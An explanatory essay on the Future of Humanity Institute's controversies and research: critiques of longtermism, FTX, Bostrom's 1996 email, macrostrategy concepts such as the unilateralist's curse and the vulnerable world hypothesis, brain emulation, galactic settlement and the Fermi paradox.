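Carla Zoe Cremer, a former FHI researcher, and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published *Democratising Risk* in 2021. They called Bostrom and Ord's approach "techno-utopian" because it combines longtermism and total utilitarianism with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to exceed present human limits. They argued that few people share these values, although policies based on them could affect everybody. They wanted researchers to separate the study of how extinction might happen from the question of why it would be bad, to draw more on established methods of risk assessment, and to give the public more say.

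Their point about values is strongest for disasters that leave people alive. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom counts "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches its full technological capability, as an existential catastrophe. A peaceful society that stayed at today's level of technology forever would qualify, though most people would not equate that with extinction. The point is weaker for extinction itself, which almost everyone wants to prevent. In *The Precipice*, Ord also defends preventing it on other grounds, including duties to past generations. Longtermists add that voters neglect people who haven't been born yet. That is a reason for governments to represent future people better, but it doesn't entitle a few philosophers to speak for them.

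In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary argues that longtermism draws attention away from the political and economic causes of suffering today. Her warning about where money and attention go is fair, but it doesn't show that future people matter less.

Criticism grew when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, was one of the movement's largest donors and had promised huge sums to longtermist causes. Ough describes a summer in which about half the people at Trajan House, including FHI staff, seemed to be travelling to and from Bankman-Fried's base in the Bahamas. Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved. *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) quotes a warning from two months before the collapse that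 relying on such rich donors created conflicts of interest.

Some critics blamed the movement's reasoning as well as its funding. In an interview earlier that year, the economist Tyler Cowen had asked Bankman-Fried about a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. With some caveats, Bankman-Fried was willing to keep playing. Ten rounds raise the expected value by 22% but leave only about a 1 in 840 chance that anything survives. This shows what can go wrong when somebody cares only about expected value. Ord and MacAskill didn't recommend doing that. Both had argued for taking other moral views seriously, and most of those views forbid fraud. No evidence has emerged that anyone at FHI knew about the fraud.

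### Eugenics and the 1996 email

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once supported longtermism, argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that transhumanism and longtermism descend from twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a president of the British Eugenics Society, and Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and 'Father' of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* adds that Bostrom has listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people might have more children, as an existential threat. His 2002 paper did list them, but it also noted that IQ scores had been rising and said that evolution was too slow for the effect to matter before other developments overtook it.

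An idea's history can't show whether it is true. FHI's work on enhancement also generally defended parental choice, while the eugenics movement often relied on state coercion. But anyone who wants to improve humanity has to decide which traits are better. Adrienne Asch objected that embryo selection lets one trait stand for a whole person, and her objection still applies when parents choose freely.

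The charge became more personal in January 2023. Torres had found an email that Bostrom sent in 1996, aged 23, to the Extropians, a transhumanist mailing list. In a discussion of offensive ways of speaking, Bostrom wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people and that he thought this was true. He also used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear the remark. When Bostrom learned that the email was about to come out, he published it himself.

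In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the email "disgusting" and said that it didn't represent his views then or now, and that he had first apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He condemned unequal access to education, nutrients and health care, which he said sometimes leads to differences in cognitive capacity. He wrote that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was not his area of expertise, and that he would leave the question to others. He denied supporting eugenics in the usual sense of the word, but favoured giving parents wide choice, including some enhancement.

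Many readers thought Bostrom's apology for a racist claim should have rejected the claim outright. One former FHI researcher told Ough the apology was "insensitive". The forum post *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI* gave both the apology and his management of the institute as reasons.

According to EdCentral, the university condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible" and opened an investigation. It suspended Bostrom and barred him from contacting his colleagues. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, according to the extract he published. The email has little bearing on the argument in *Astronomical Waste*, which gives every life equal weight, but it further damaged FHI's reputation two months after FTX collapsed. While Bostrom was suspended, his staff could not get clear answers about the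 institute's future, because the university would discuss it only with the director.

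## What did FHI mean by macrostrategy, and what did it find?

FHI used "macrostrategy" to mean the study of how present actions connect to humanity's long-term outcomes. Its researchers looked for guidance that would hold even when nobody could predict the details, for example on which technologies should come first and when a well-meaning person should hold back from acting alone. They produced several clear arguments and some useful models, but there is very little evidence on whether the advice works. According to Sandberg, the name emerged only in FHI's later years, although the work goes back to Bostrom's early papers on existential risk and astronomical waste.

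### Considerations that reverse the answer

A crucial consideration is an idea or fact that would radically change which course of action looks best. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, compares it to a hiker's discovery that the magnet in the compass has come loose, which makes even very careful course adjustments worthless. Sandberg writes that much of FHI's macrostrategy consisted of looking for such considerations.

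Several of them can bear on one question and point in opposite directions. Bostrom's example is whether to fund nanotechnology, and he takes some of the steps from Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*:

1. Fund it, because it could greatly improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
2. Don't, because armies or terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Fund it after all. Somebody will develop it sooner or later, and it had better be responsible people.
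4. Don't. Responsible people are already ahead, so more money would only leave less time to prepare.
5. Fund it now. Nobody will prepare seriously until a big project is under way, and a project that starts early will take longer, which leaves more time.
6. Don't. Superintelligence should come first, because it could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could not remove the dangers of superintelligence.
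7. Don't oppose it either. Scientists would resent the opposition and stop cooperating on matters where a small group could make a difference.

Bostrom stops there, but he sees no reason to think the chain ends there. He expects such chains mostly when people try to maximise well-being over the whole future. People who want to live a good ordinary life can learn from the billions who have tried, but nobody has any experience of most of what a longtermist cares about.

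If the next argument may reverse the answer again, it isn't obvious why anyone should act on the current one. Bostrom advises avoiding hasty and irreversible steps, funding more analysis, and changing one's estimates by less than a striking new argument seems to warrant. He also suggests giving more weight to nearer goals and building up civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely. This is sensible, but waiting is also a choice, and at step 5 it is the wrong one. In this chain, all seven steps are about whether to support nanotechnology. Preparing for its dangers looks good at nearly every step, so somebody could start on that without knowing where the chain ends.

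Bostrom also proposed "signposts", meaning goals that are easy to recognise and probably good. In 2014 he tentatively wanted slower progress in AI, computer hardware, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, and faster progress in controlling AI and enhancing human cognition. He wanted whichever team first built advanced AI to be years ahead of its rivals, so that it could slow down for safety. He couldn't tell whether economic growth was good or bad. He suggested that a secretary who sets up a mailing list for Oxford's computer scientists might be making the world slightly worse by speeding up AI. He called the growth of effective altruism "robustly good", but the collapse of FTX eight years later showed that it carried more risk than it had seemed to.

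### The order in which technologies arrive

Much of that list follows from differential technological development, a principle that Bostrom published in 2002, before FHI existed. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them, and it doesn't require preventing any invention forever. If amateurs will be able to make a deadly virus in 2040, and a system for catching outbreaks early will be ready in 2050, delaying the first by four years and speeding up the second by six would eliminate the dangerous decade between them.

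In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) suggests speeding up the monitoring of disease outbreaks and discouraging research on enriching uranium with lasers, because such research could make bomb material easier to produce.

The case against the principle is mainly practical. People often can't tell in advance what a technology will do, and inventions lead to other inventions. A machine that synthesises DNA can help make a vaccine or a pathogen. Careful researchers who hold back may lose the race to careless ones. The principle also offers no lasting protection if destroying things is still easier than defending them once the technologies for both are mature. It therefore works best for technologies that are mostly protective or mostly harmful, and many of the important ones are neither.

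### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that ten laboratories have each found a way to make a virus more infectious, and each must decide whether to publish. Publication would do more harm than good. All ten want what is best for everyone, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that at least one publishes. That chance rises to 64% with twenty laboratories and 92% with fifty.

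*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem after the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. The problem can arise even if nobody is selfish and people's judgments are unbiased on average. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and a landowner, Thomas Austin, decided that a few would do little harm. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block a good project, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto.

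Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. People in this position should become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, by enough to cancel the bias. If they can talk, they should share their evidence, though this may be unsafe when the evidence is an information hazard. If they can't, each should assume that everyone else has decided against acting, because one person's decision changes the result only in that case. They can also leave the decision to a law or a majority vote. In the example above, the chance that most of the ten laboratories would wrongly favour publication is about three in a million. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, the next year.

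An obvious worry is that all this favours inaction. The paper's own model gives a fairly reassuring answer. Proposals vary in value around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do people's errors in judging them. When four people can act, the best rule is for each to act only if their own estimate is above 1. The model then gives these results:

| Chance that at least one of four people acts | Each acts if their estimate is above 0 | Each acts if their estimate is above 1 |
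|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposal, true value −1 | 50% | 9% |
| Good proposal, true value +1 | 99.9% | 94% |

Caution prevents most of the harm and loses little of the good, because a good proposal needs only one person to clear the bar.

But the model leaves out shared prejudices, which real groups have. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted to keep them secret. Bostrom and colleagues admit that unilateral action may have done more good than harm overall. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that the curse may have helped to correct for scholars' excessive deference in the past, and that science is much less deferential now.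 This is plausible, but they offer no data for it.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory and asks where it matters. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch those effects. International negotiations also restrain most states already. Armstrong would apply the principle where no such safeguards exist, which he thinks is most likely with rare extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. This would exempt most ordinary innovation, which answers much of the worry about mavericks.

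### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In a 2019 paper, Bostrom asks what would happen if even one careless or malicious person could destroy a city. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey because the material for a bomb is very hard to make. Bostrom thinks many cities would have been lost if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Bertrand Russell raised a version of this general worry in the House of Lords in 1945, long before FHI existed.

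The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
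- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom distinguishes four ways it could happen:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy enough for a few malicious people | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make at home |
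| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to cause it | Weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation |
| 2b | Many people each gain by doing slight damage | Global warming of 15°C or more instead of about 3°C |
| 0 | A technology that seemed safe has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter |

Bostrom considers several responses and finds most of them inadequate. He thinks ending all invention is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe. Making people kinder wouldn't prevent a type 1 disaster if one person who didn't change could still cause it. He concludes that a general defence would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

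He illustrates this policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He estimates that it would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output. Policing would address type 1, while governance would address type 2a and compel reluctant states to police their own citizens. Neither would do much about type 0, in which even a perfectly coordinated world would go ahead with a dangerous technology by mistake.

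Bostrom lists many of the objections himself. Surveillance on this scale could protect a despot from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. Even a system kept on standby would be risky, because somebody might later switch it on for worse purposes. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the data. He also argues against waiting for a clear danger before building the system, since that would take years and the world might have only days to respond.

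A more serious objection follows from FHI's own definitions. Permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe, but losing 15% of the population does not, because humanity could recover. Building the Panopticon could therefore replace a terrible but temporary disaster with a permanent one. Judging whether that risk is worth taking requires comparing the chance of a black ball with the chance of lasting tyranny, and Bostrom estimates neither.

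He regards the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He gives a reason for more surveillance and global governance but doesn't judge whether they would be good overall. As first steps, he suggests background checks in some biology laboratories and having a small number of closely monitored companies supply DNA. These measures are easier to defend than the Panopticon, and they would be worth considering even if the hypothesis is false.

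### A single decision-maker

Global governance strong enough to overrule any state would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, one dominant superpower or a superintelligent machine.

The case for a singleton is that it could solve problems that rival states can't. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and disarming would have saved them trillions of dollars, yet after decades of talks they had disarmed only partly. A singleton could ban the weapons and inspect everyone. It could also prevent an arms race over a future technology.

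The argument against a singleton is that it would have no rivals to correct it. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, no other country would be left to show a better way or to take in refugees. Weaker arrangements can also achieve something, and Bostrom partly credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Since a bad singleton might last forever, the case for creating one depends heavily on being able to tell beforehand whether it would be good.

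### Does faster growth make the world safer?

Bostrom left the question of economic growth open in 2014. Aschenbrenner later developed his FHI model of growth and safety with the economist Philip Trammell. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), they conclude that faster growth usually lowers the total risk, even if it raises the risk for a while.

In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Suppose humanity faces a risk of 0.2% a year for a century, after which technology makes it safe. Its chance of surviving is e^(−0.002 × 100), or 82%. If progress were twice as fast, the dangerous period would last fifty years and the chance would be 90%. If technology never makes the world safe, catastrophe is certain at either speed. Stopping progress is the worst choice in this model, because a yearly risk that never falls makes catastrophe certain eventually.

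To explain why the risk might fall, they add a choice between consumption and safety. The yearly risk is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β, where *A* is the most that people could consume with the available technology and *x* is the share they do consume, giving up the rest for safety. The model requires β to be larger than α. With α = 1 and β = 2, technology that doubles *A* also doubles the risk if people still consume everything they can. If they keep their consumption at its old level, *x* halves and the risk is multiplied by 2 × ¼, so it falls by half. People choose more safety as they get richer, so the risk rises at first and then falls, as some economists think pollution does.

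This result applies only to speeding up everything together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that promoting vaccines while discouraging ways to engineer pathogens may well do more good than faster research across the board. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, uses their work to argue against technological pauses in general. That goes too far, because the result doesn't cover slowing one dangerous technology while the others advance.

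The source of the danger also matters. The examples above involve state risk, which comes from living with a technology, as opposed to transition risk, which comes from inventing it. If every new experiment has a fixed chance of disaster, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, and never doing them lowers it. But if rushing makes each experiment more dangerous, faster growth adds to transition risk. In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) account for both kinds of risk and find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

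Trammell and Aschenbrenner's weakest assumption is that somebody sensible chooses how much to spend on safety. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a critic of the first draft pointed out that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports this concern with a model in which companies race to build human-level AI when the market is large enough, even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently extreme policy failures would reverse their result, but such failures may be the normal case with AI.

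### Macrostrategy in 2026

Researchers still use these ideas, mostly to study how fast AI should advance. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction between state and transition risk, which Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence*, to proposals for slowing AI companies down. If a company makes the same progress over more months, it spends longer with dangerous models and takes the same risks in building new ones. Slowing down therefore helps only if the company uses the extra time to make its models safer. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. A company can reduce this to 8% if it begins with safety research alone, then develops its models up to a year late, and the research is productive enough. But the 75% is another group's judgement, and nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes.

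Most of macrostrategy is hard to test. The arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse is correct, but it doesn't show how often people's errors are independent. Survival can't refute the vulnerable world hypothesis, because the next technology might always be the black ball. The growth model has somewhat more support. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the data seem consistent with models in which societies put more weight on safety over time. But that evidence is about ordinary dangers, which societies can survive and learn from. Researchers could test some of the smaller claims, but not advice about the next thousand years. For example, they could give groups a decision that any member can take alone and check whether the proposed rules improve the results.

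## What did FHI work out about brain emulation, alien life and space settlement?

FHI's researchers concluded that a civilisation not far ahead of ours could send self-copying machines to millions of other galaxies. They also thought that people could copy a human brain into software by about 2050, if fairly simple models of nerve cells proved good enough. They argued that the absence of visible aliens is unsurprising and is only weak evidence that humanity will destroy itself. The brain forecast now looks optimistic. The argument about aliens has held up better, though it depends on how little anyone knows about the origin of life.

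Much of the work on space was part of Grand Futures, a programme to find the physical limits on what any civilisation could achieve. Sandberg's book of the same name was still unpublished when FHI closed.

### Designing what nobody can build yet

Exploratory engineering means using known physics to work out what a technology could do before anyone is able to build it. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did something similar in 1903, when he calculated how a liquid-fuelled rocket could reach orbit, 54 years before one did. The method gives a lower bound on what is possible, because if one design would work, future engineers can do at least that well, perhaps by quite different means. It can't show when they will do it or whether they will want to.

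Drexler pioneered exploratory engineering before he joined FHI in 2011, so Sandberg is wrong to list it among the concepts invented at FHI and to say that Drexler pioneered it there. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) cites an appendix on the method in Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*.

### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation is software that copies the functional structure of a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does. After FHI's 2007 workshop on the subject, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a roadmap with three stages:

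1. **Scan.** Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are 50 nanometres across or less, so the workshop thought the images would need a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.
2. **Interpret.** Software corrects distortions, follows each nerve cell from slice to slice, finds the synapses that connect the cells, and estimates how each part behaves.
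3. **Simulate.** A computer updates all the parts from moment to moment, and connects the model to a simulated body and surroundings.

None of this requires knowing how a brain produces thought. Someone can run an old video game on a new computer by imitating the old chip's operations, without understanding the game or simulating the individual electrons in the chip. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brains also have a level of detail below which nothing affects behaviour, and they admit that emulation would be infeasible without one.

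Where the cut-off lies makes an enormous difference to the computing needed for a human brain:

| What the model tracks | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second | Affordable by (supercomputer trend) | Affordable by (ordinary computer trend) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Each neuron's firing | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
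| Small molecules as well | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| Proteins as well | 10^7 | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| Every molecule separately | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

"Affordable" here means that $1 million buys enough processing power. The electrical model divides the brain's neurons into 10^15 small compartments, each needing about 1,000 operations per step and 10,000 steps a second, for a total of 10^22 operations a second. Most people at the workshop expected the level of detail required to be somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the behavior of small molecules. The processing power needed differs ten-million-fold across that range. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the electrical model is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century.

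Computing prices have fallen more slowly than the faster of the two trends implied. Frontier in Tennessee, the first supercomputer publicly known to sustain 10^18 operations a second, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million.

### From flies to people

In March 2026 a company called Eon Systems connected a software copy of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the copy has 139,255 neurons and about fifty million synapses, and it walks, turns and grooms its antennae without using any recorded movements. But it can't form memories, because the model has no rules for changing its synapses. It therefore falls short of the 2008 roadmap's insect milestone, which included learning. The roadmap also suggested training an animal before scanning it, to test whether the copy remembered.

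In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computers could already simulate an insect's brain, but scientists lacked the wiring diagrams. These diagrams have since improved a lot. In *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) present a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, made by the Janelia research campus, Google and partners. It covers about 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections and took ten years, according to BriefTea's *Google maps fruit fly brain after ten-year project*. A human brain has around 600,000 times as many neurons.

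Sandberg writes that many of the "blue-sky visions" of 2007 are now practical reality. That is fair for mapping small brains, but much less so for turning a map into a working copy. Researchers are moving on to mapping the mouse brain, but Agencia SINC's *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable* reports growing evidence that a map is far from enough to understand how a brain works. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

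Scientists at Stanford are trying a different route. They want to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on data they will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. Even if it works, a model trained to imitate brain data needn't be a copy of any particular person. I therefore don't expect human emulation before 2050 without a great deal of help from AI.

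If brain emulation arrives, emulated people could keep backup copies of themselves and live anywhere a computer can run. They would also be easy to transport. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a gram of diamond, with two types of carbon atom standing for ones and zeros, could store the brain connections of everybody in Britain.

### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know how hard it would be to settle every galaxy within reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that nature does, and to automate any task. Their plan goes like this:

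1. **Build a small self-copying machine.** An acorn weighs about a gram and grows into something that makes more acorns. They allow 30 grams for a machine that lands on an asteroid and builds whatever it needs, including copies of itself.
2. **Give it a way to stop.** Nearly all of the launch weight is the rocket that slows the machine down at the far end. With a nuclear fission rocket, stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light takes a 35-tonne probe.
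3. **Collect the Sun's energy.** Robots dismantle Mercury and turn it into a swarm of mirrors around the Sun. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels, and each batch of mirrors powers the mining of a bigger one. The planet is gone in 31 years.
4. **Fire the probes.** Electromagnetic launchers aim directly at each galaxy, with spares in case of collisions with dust. The machines that arrive build their own launchers and settle the surrounding stars.

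| | Fission rocket | Fusion rocket | Antimatter rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (share of light speed) | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Weight of each probe | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Number of probes | 231 million | 1.5 billion | 165 billion |
| Time to collect the energy | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |

The result doesn't depend much on the payload being tiny. With a 500-tonne machine, based on a detailed design from 1980, collecting the energy takes about 900 to 11,000 years, which is still very short on a cosmic timescale.

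It depends far more on dust. At 99% of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with roughly the energy of a grenade, and the number of spare probes needed grows exponentially with the number of specks. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that it takes about 31 probes for one to reach the furthest galaxies, which they round up to 40. With ten times as much dangerous dust, it would take 31^10, or roughly 800 trillion. They acknowledge that travel beyond our local group of galaxies would then be problematic, though their calculation leaves out shielding. Nobody knows how to build a machine that still works after a billion years in flight.

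The main implication for humanity is that the future could be much larger than even Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* suggested, since that paper's calculation covered only one supercluster. The future could also be safer. Sandberg describes theoretical work at FHI showing that something can survive indefinitely if its number of backups grows, even surprisingly slowly. Suppose each copy has a 50% chance of being lost in any century, independently of the others, and the survivors replace the losses. A civilisation that starts with ten copies, and adds two each time its age doubles, has only about a 0.2% chance of ever losing them all. After a million centuries it would need around 50 copies. This result depends on the losses being independent, which they might not be, because a hostile AI or a war could follow the settlers from one copy to the next.

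### Where is everybody?

If settling the universe is so easy, it is odd that nobody seems to have done it. This is the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where are they?" in 1950. The usual version concerns only our own galaxy, and Armstrong and Sandberg strengthened it by including others. Aliens who set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies, and those who left five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light could have come from 388 million.

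Hanson argued in 1998 that at least one step between dead matter and a civilisation that spreads across space must be very unlikely. He called this the Great Filter, and where it lies matters for our own survival. If the filter is the origin of life, humanity is already past it, but if civilisations nearly always destroy themselves before they spread, it is still ahead. Bostrom wrote in 2008 that he hoped searches for extraterrestrial life would find nothing, because life on Mars that arose independently would suggest that the early steps are easy.

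One reply is that aliens may not want to expand. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that this would have to be true of every faction in every civilisation, since one religious sect or group of fugitives could launch the probes by itself. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) argues instead that exponential growth is not sustainable for intelligent civilisations. This is more convincing against a slow wave of colonies that use up each star before moving on than against the plan above, which needs only a few decades of rapid growth around one star and then two or three rounds of copying. Aliens might also be here and hiding, which Armstrong and Sandberg concede would be fairly easy.

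"Eternity in Six Hours" argues that self-destruction is a weaker explanation than before for why we see no aliens, because nearly every civilization in millions of galaxies would have to destroy itself before launching its first probes. I find this only partly reassuring. Someone who already thought near-certain extinction plausible would have more reason to worry, unless there were a better explanation for the absence of aliens.

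### Why an empty galaxy shouldn't surprise us

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) attributes the paradox to a mistake about averages. People usually estimate the number of alien civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form, the share of suitable planets where life begins, and how long a civilisation stays detectable. They put in a best guess for each factor and get a large number.

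A simplified example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the chance of a civilisation arising at any given star is the product of nine factors, and we know only that each is between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Each factor averages 0.1, so the best guess for the product is one in a billion. With that figure, we would expect 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 in 10^44.

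But we don't know that the factors are all 0.1. If two of them are 0.01 instead, the expected number drops from 100 to 1. Sandberg and colleagues drew all nine at random many times, and the galaxy came out empty in 21.45% of cases. The average is still 100, because a few very crowded galaxies raise it, but the median is about 9.

They then did the same with the real equation, in two ways. First they mixed and matched the values that other scientists had published for each factor. Then they used their own judgement of the uncertainty, which is greatest for the origin of life. Nobody knows how often chemistry produces something that can evolve, and they argue that the plausible rates span at least 200 orders of magnitude. Finally, they updated the second estimate on different kinds of evidence that nobody is out there:

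| | Alone in our galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published values, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| Their own estimate | 52% | 38% |
| No signals from 1,000 nearby stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisations in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers have ever reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

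The 38% comes largely from one assumption, the width of the paper's distribution for the rate at which life begins. Its standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude, which puts more than a third of the probability on rates so low that life would be unlikely to begin elsewhere, even with all the planets in the observable universe. With a standard deviation of 10 orders of magnitude, the 38% would fall to around 10%, which matches the figure from the published values. Even 10% is far too high for an empty sky to be a paradox, so the paper's main claim would still hold.

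The paper also bears on the Great Filter. When evidence shows that a product of several factors is smaller than expected, we should usually lower our estimate of the most uncertain factor the most, which here is the origin of life. Seeing no aliens lowers the median estimate of the share of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but lowers the median estimate of a civilisation's lifespan by a factor of two at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence gives us very little reason to expect extinction. This would change if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about our past to less than about seven orders of magnitude, which is why discovering a second origin of life on Mars would still be bad news.

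Katja Grace also raised an anthropic objection in 2010. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is evidence that many civilisations reach our stage, and if many do, something must stop them from spreading. The objection applies only to people who accept the assumption, including those who use it to escape the doomsday argument.

### How hard were the steps behind us?

The fossil record is another clue to whether life is rare. Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that because intelligence took so long to appear, it probably required several very unlikely steps. Earth has been habitable for around four billion years and has perhaps another billion left before the Sun makes it too hot for complex life. If the steps were easy, we would probably have appeared much sooner.

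The dates can't show directly how hard each step was. If a planet is habitable for 5 billion years and needs two steps, one taking 50 billion years on average and the other 500 billion, both will happen in time on about one such planet in 2,000. On those planets, each step takes about 1.7 billion years on average, although one is ten times harder than the other. Observers exist only on those planets, so they will always find a history in which the steps seem to take a manageable time.

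Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg, Drexler and the biologist Michael Bonsall took this further in *The timing of evolutionary transitions suggests intelligent life is rare* (2021). They combined the dates of several transitions, including the origins of life, complex cells and intelligence, with very broad initial assumptions about how long each would normally take. They found that the expected times probably exceed the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. This is good news for our prospects, since it puts the filter behind us.

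This argument assumes that the delays were a matter of luck. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills and colleagues, 2025) suggests that complex life may instead have had to wait for the environment to change, for example for oxygen to build up. If so, intelligence could be fairly common on planets like ours, and the silence would need another explanation.

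Hanson used the same reasoning about hard steps to reach a very different conclusion. He was an FHI associate, and his three co-authors on *If loud aliens explain human earliness, quiet aliens are also rare* (2021) worked elsewhere. Hard steps are more likely to happen on planets that last longer, and some small stars will shine for trillions of years, so most civilisations should appear far in the future. Hanson explains why we are here so early by proposing that "grabby" aliens expand quickly and fill the universe, which prevents anyone new from appearing later. On this model, they already control 40–50% of the universe, and we would meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. We wouldn't see them yet because they would be travelling almost as fast as their own light.

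That would leave humanity with much less room. Hanson and his colleagues estimate that each expanding civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, compared with the 4.1 billion that antimatter probes could reach in an empty universe. But our early arrival is a puzzle only if planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. The paper on evolutionary transitions predicts that the smallest stars have no habitable planets, and astronomers may be able to settle whether that is true.

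### Aliens who are waiting for the cold

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggested in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2016) that we may see no aliens because advanced ones have already explored the universe and gone to sleep. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that lie dormant through a hot summer.

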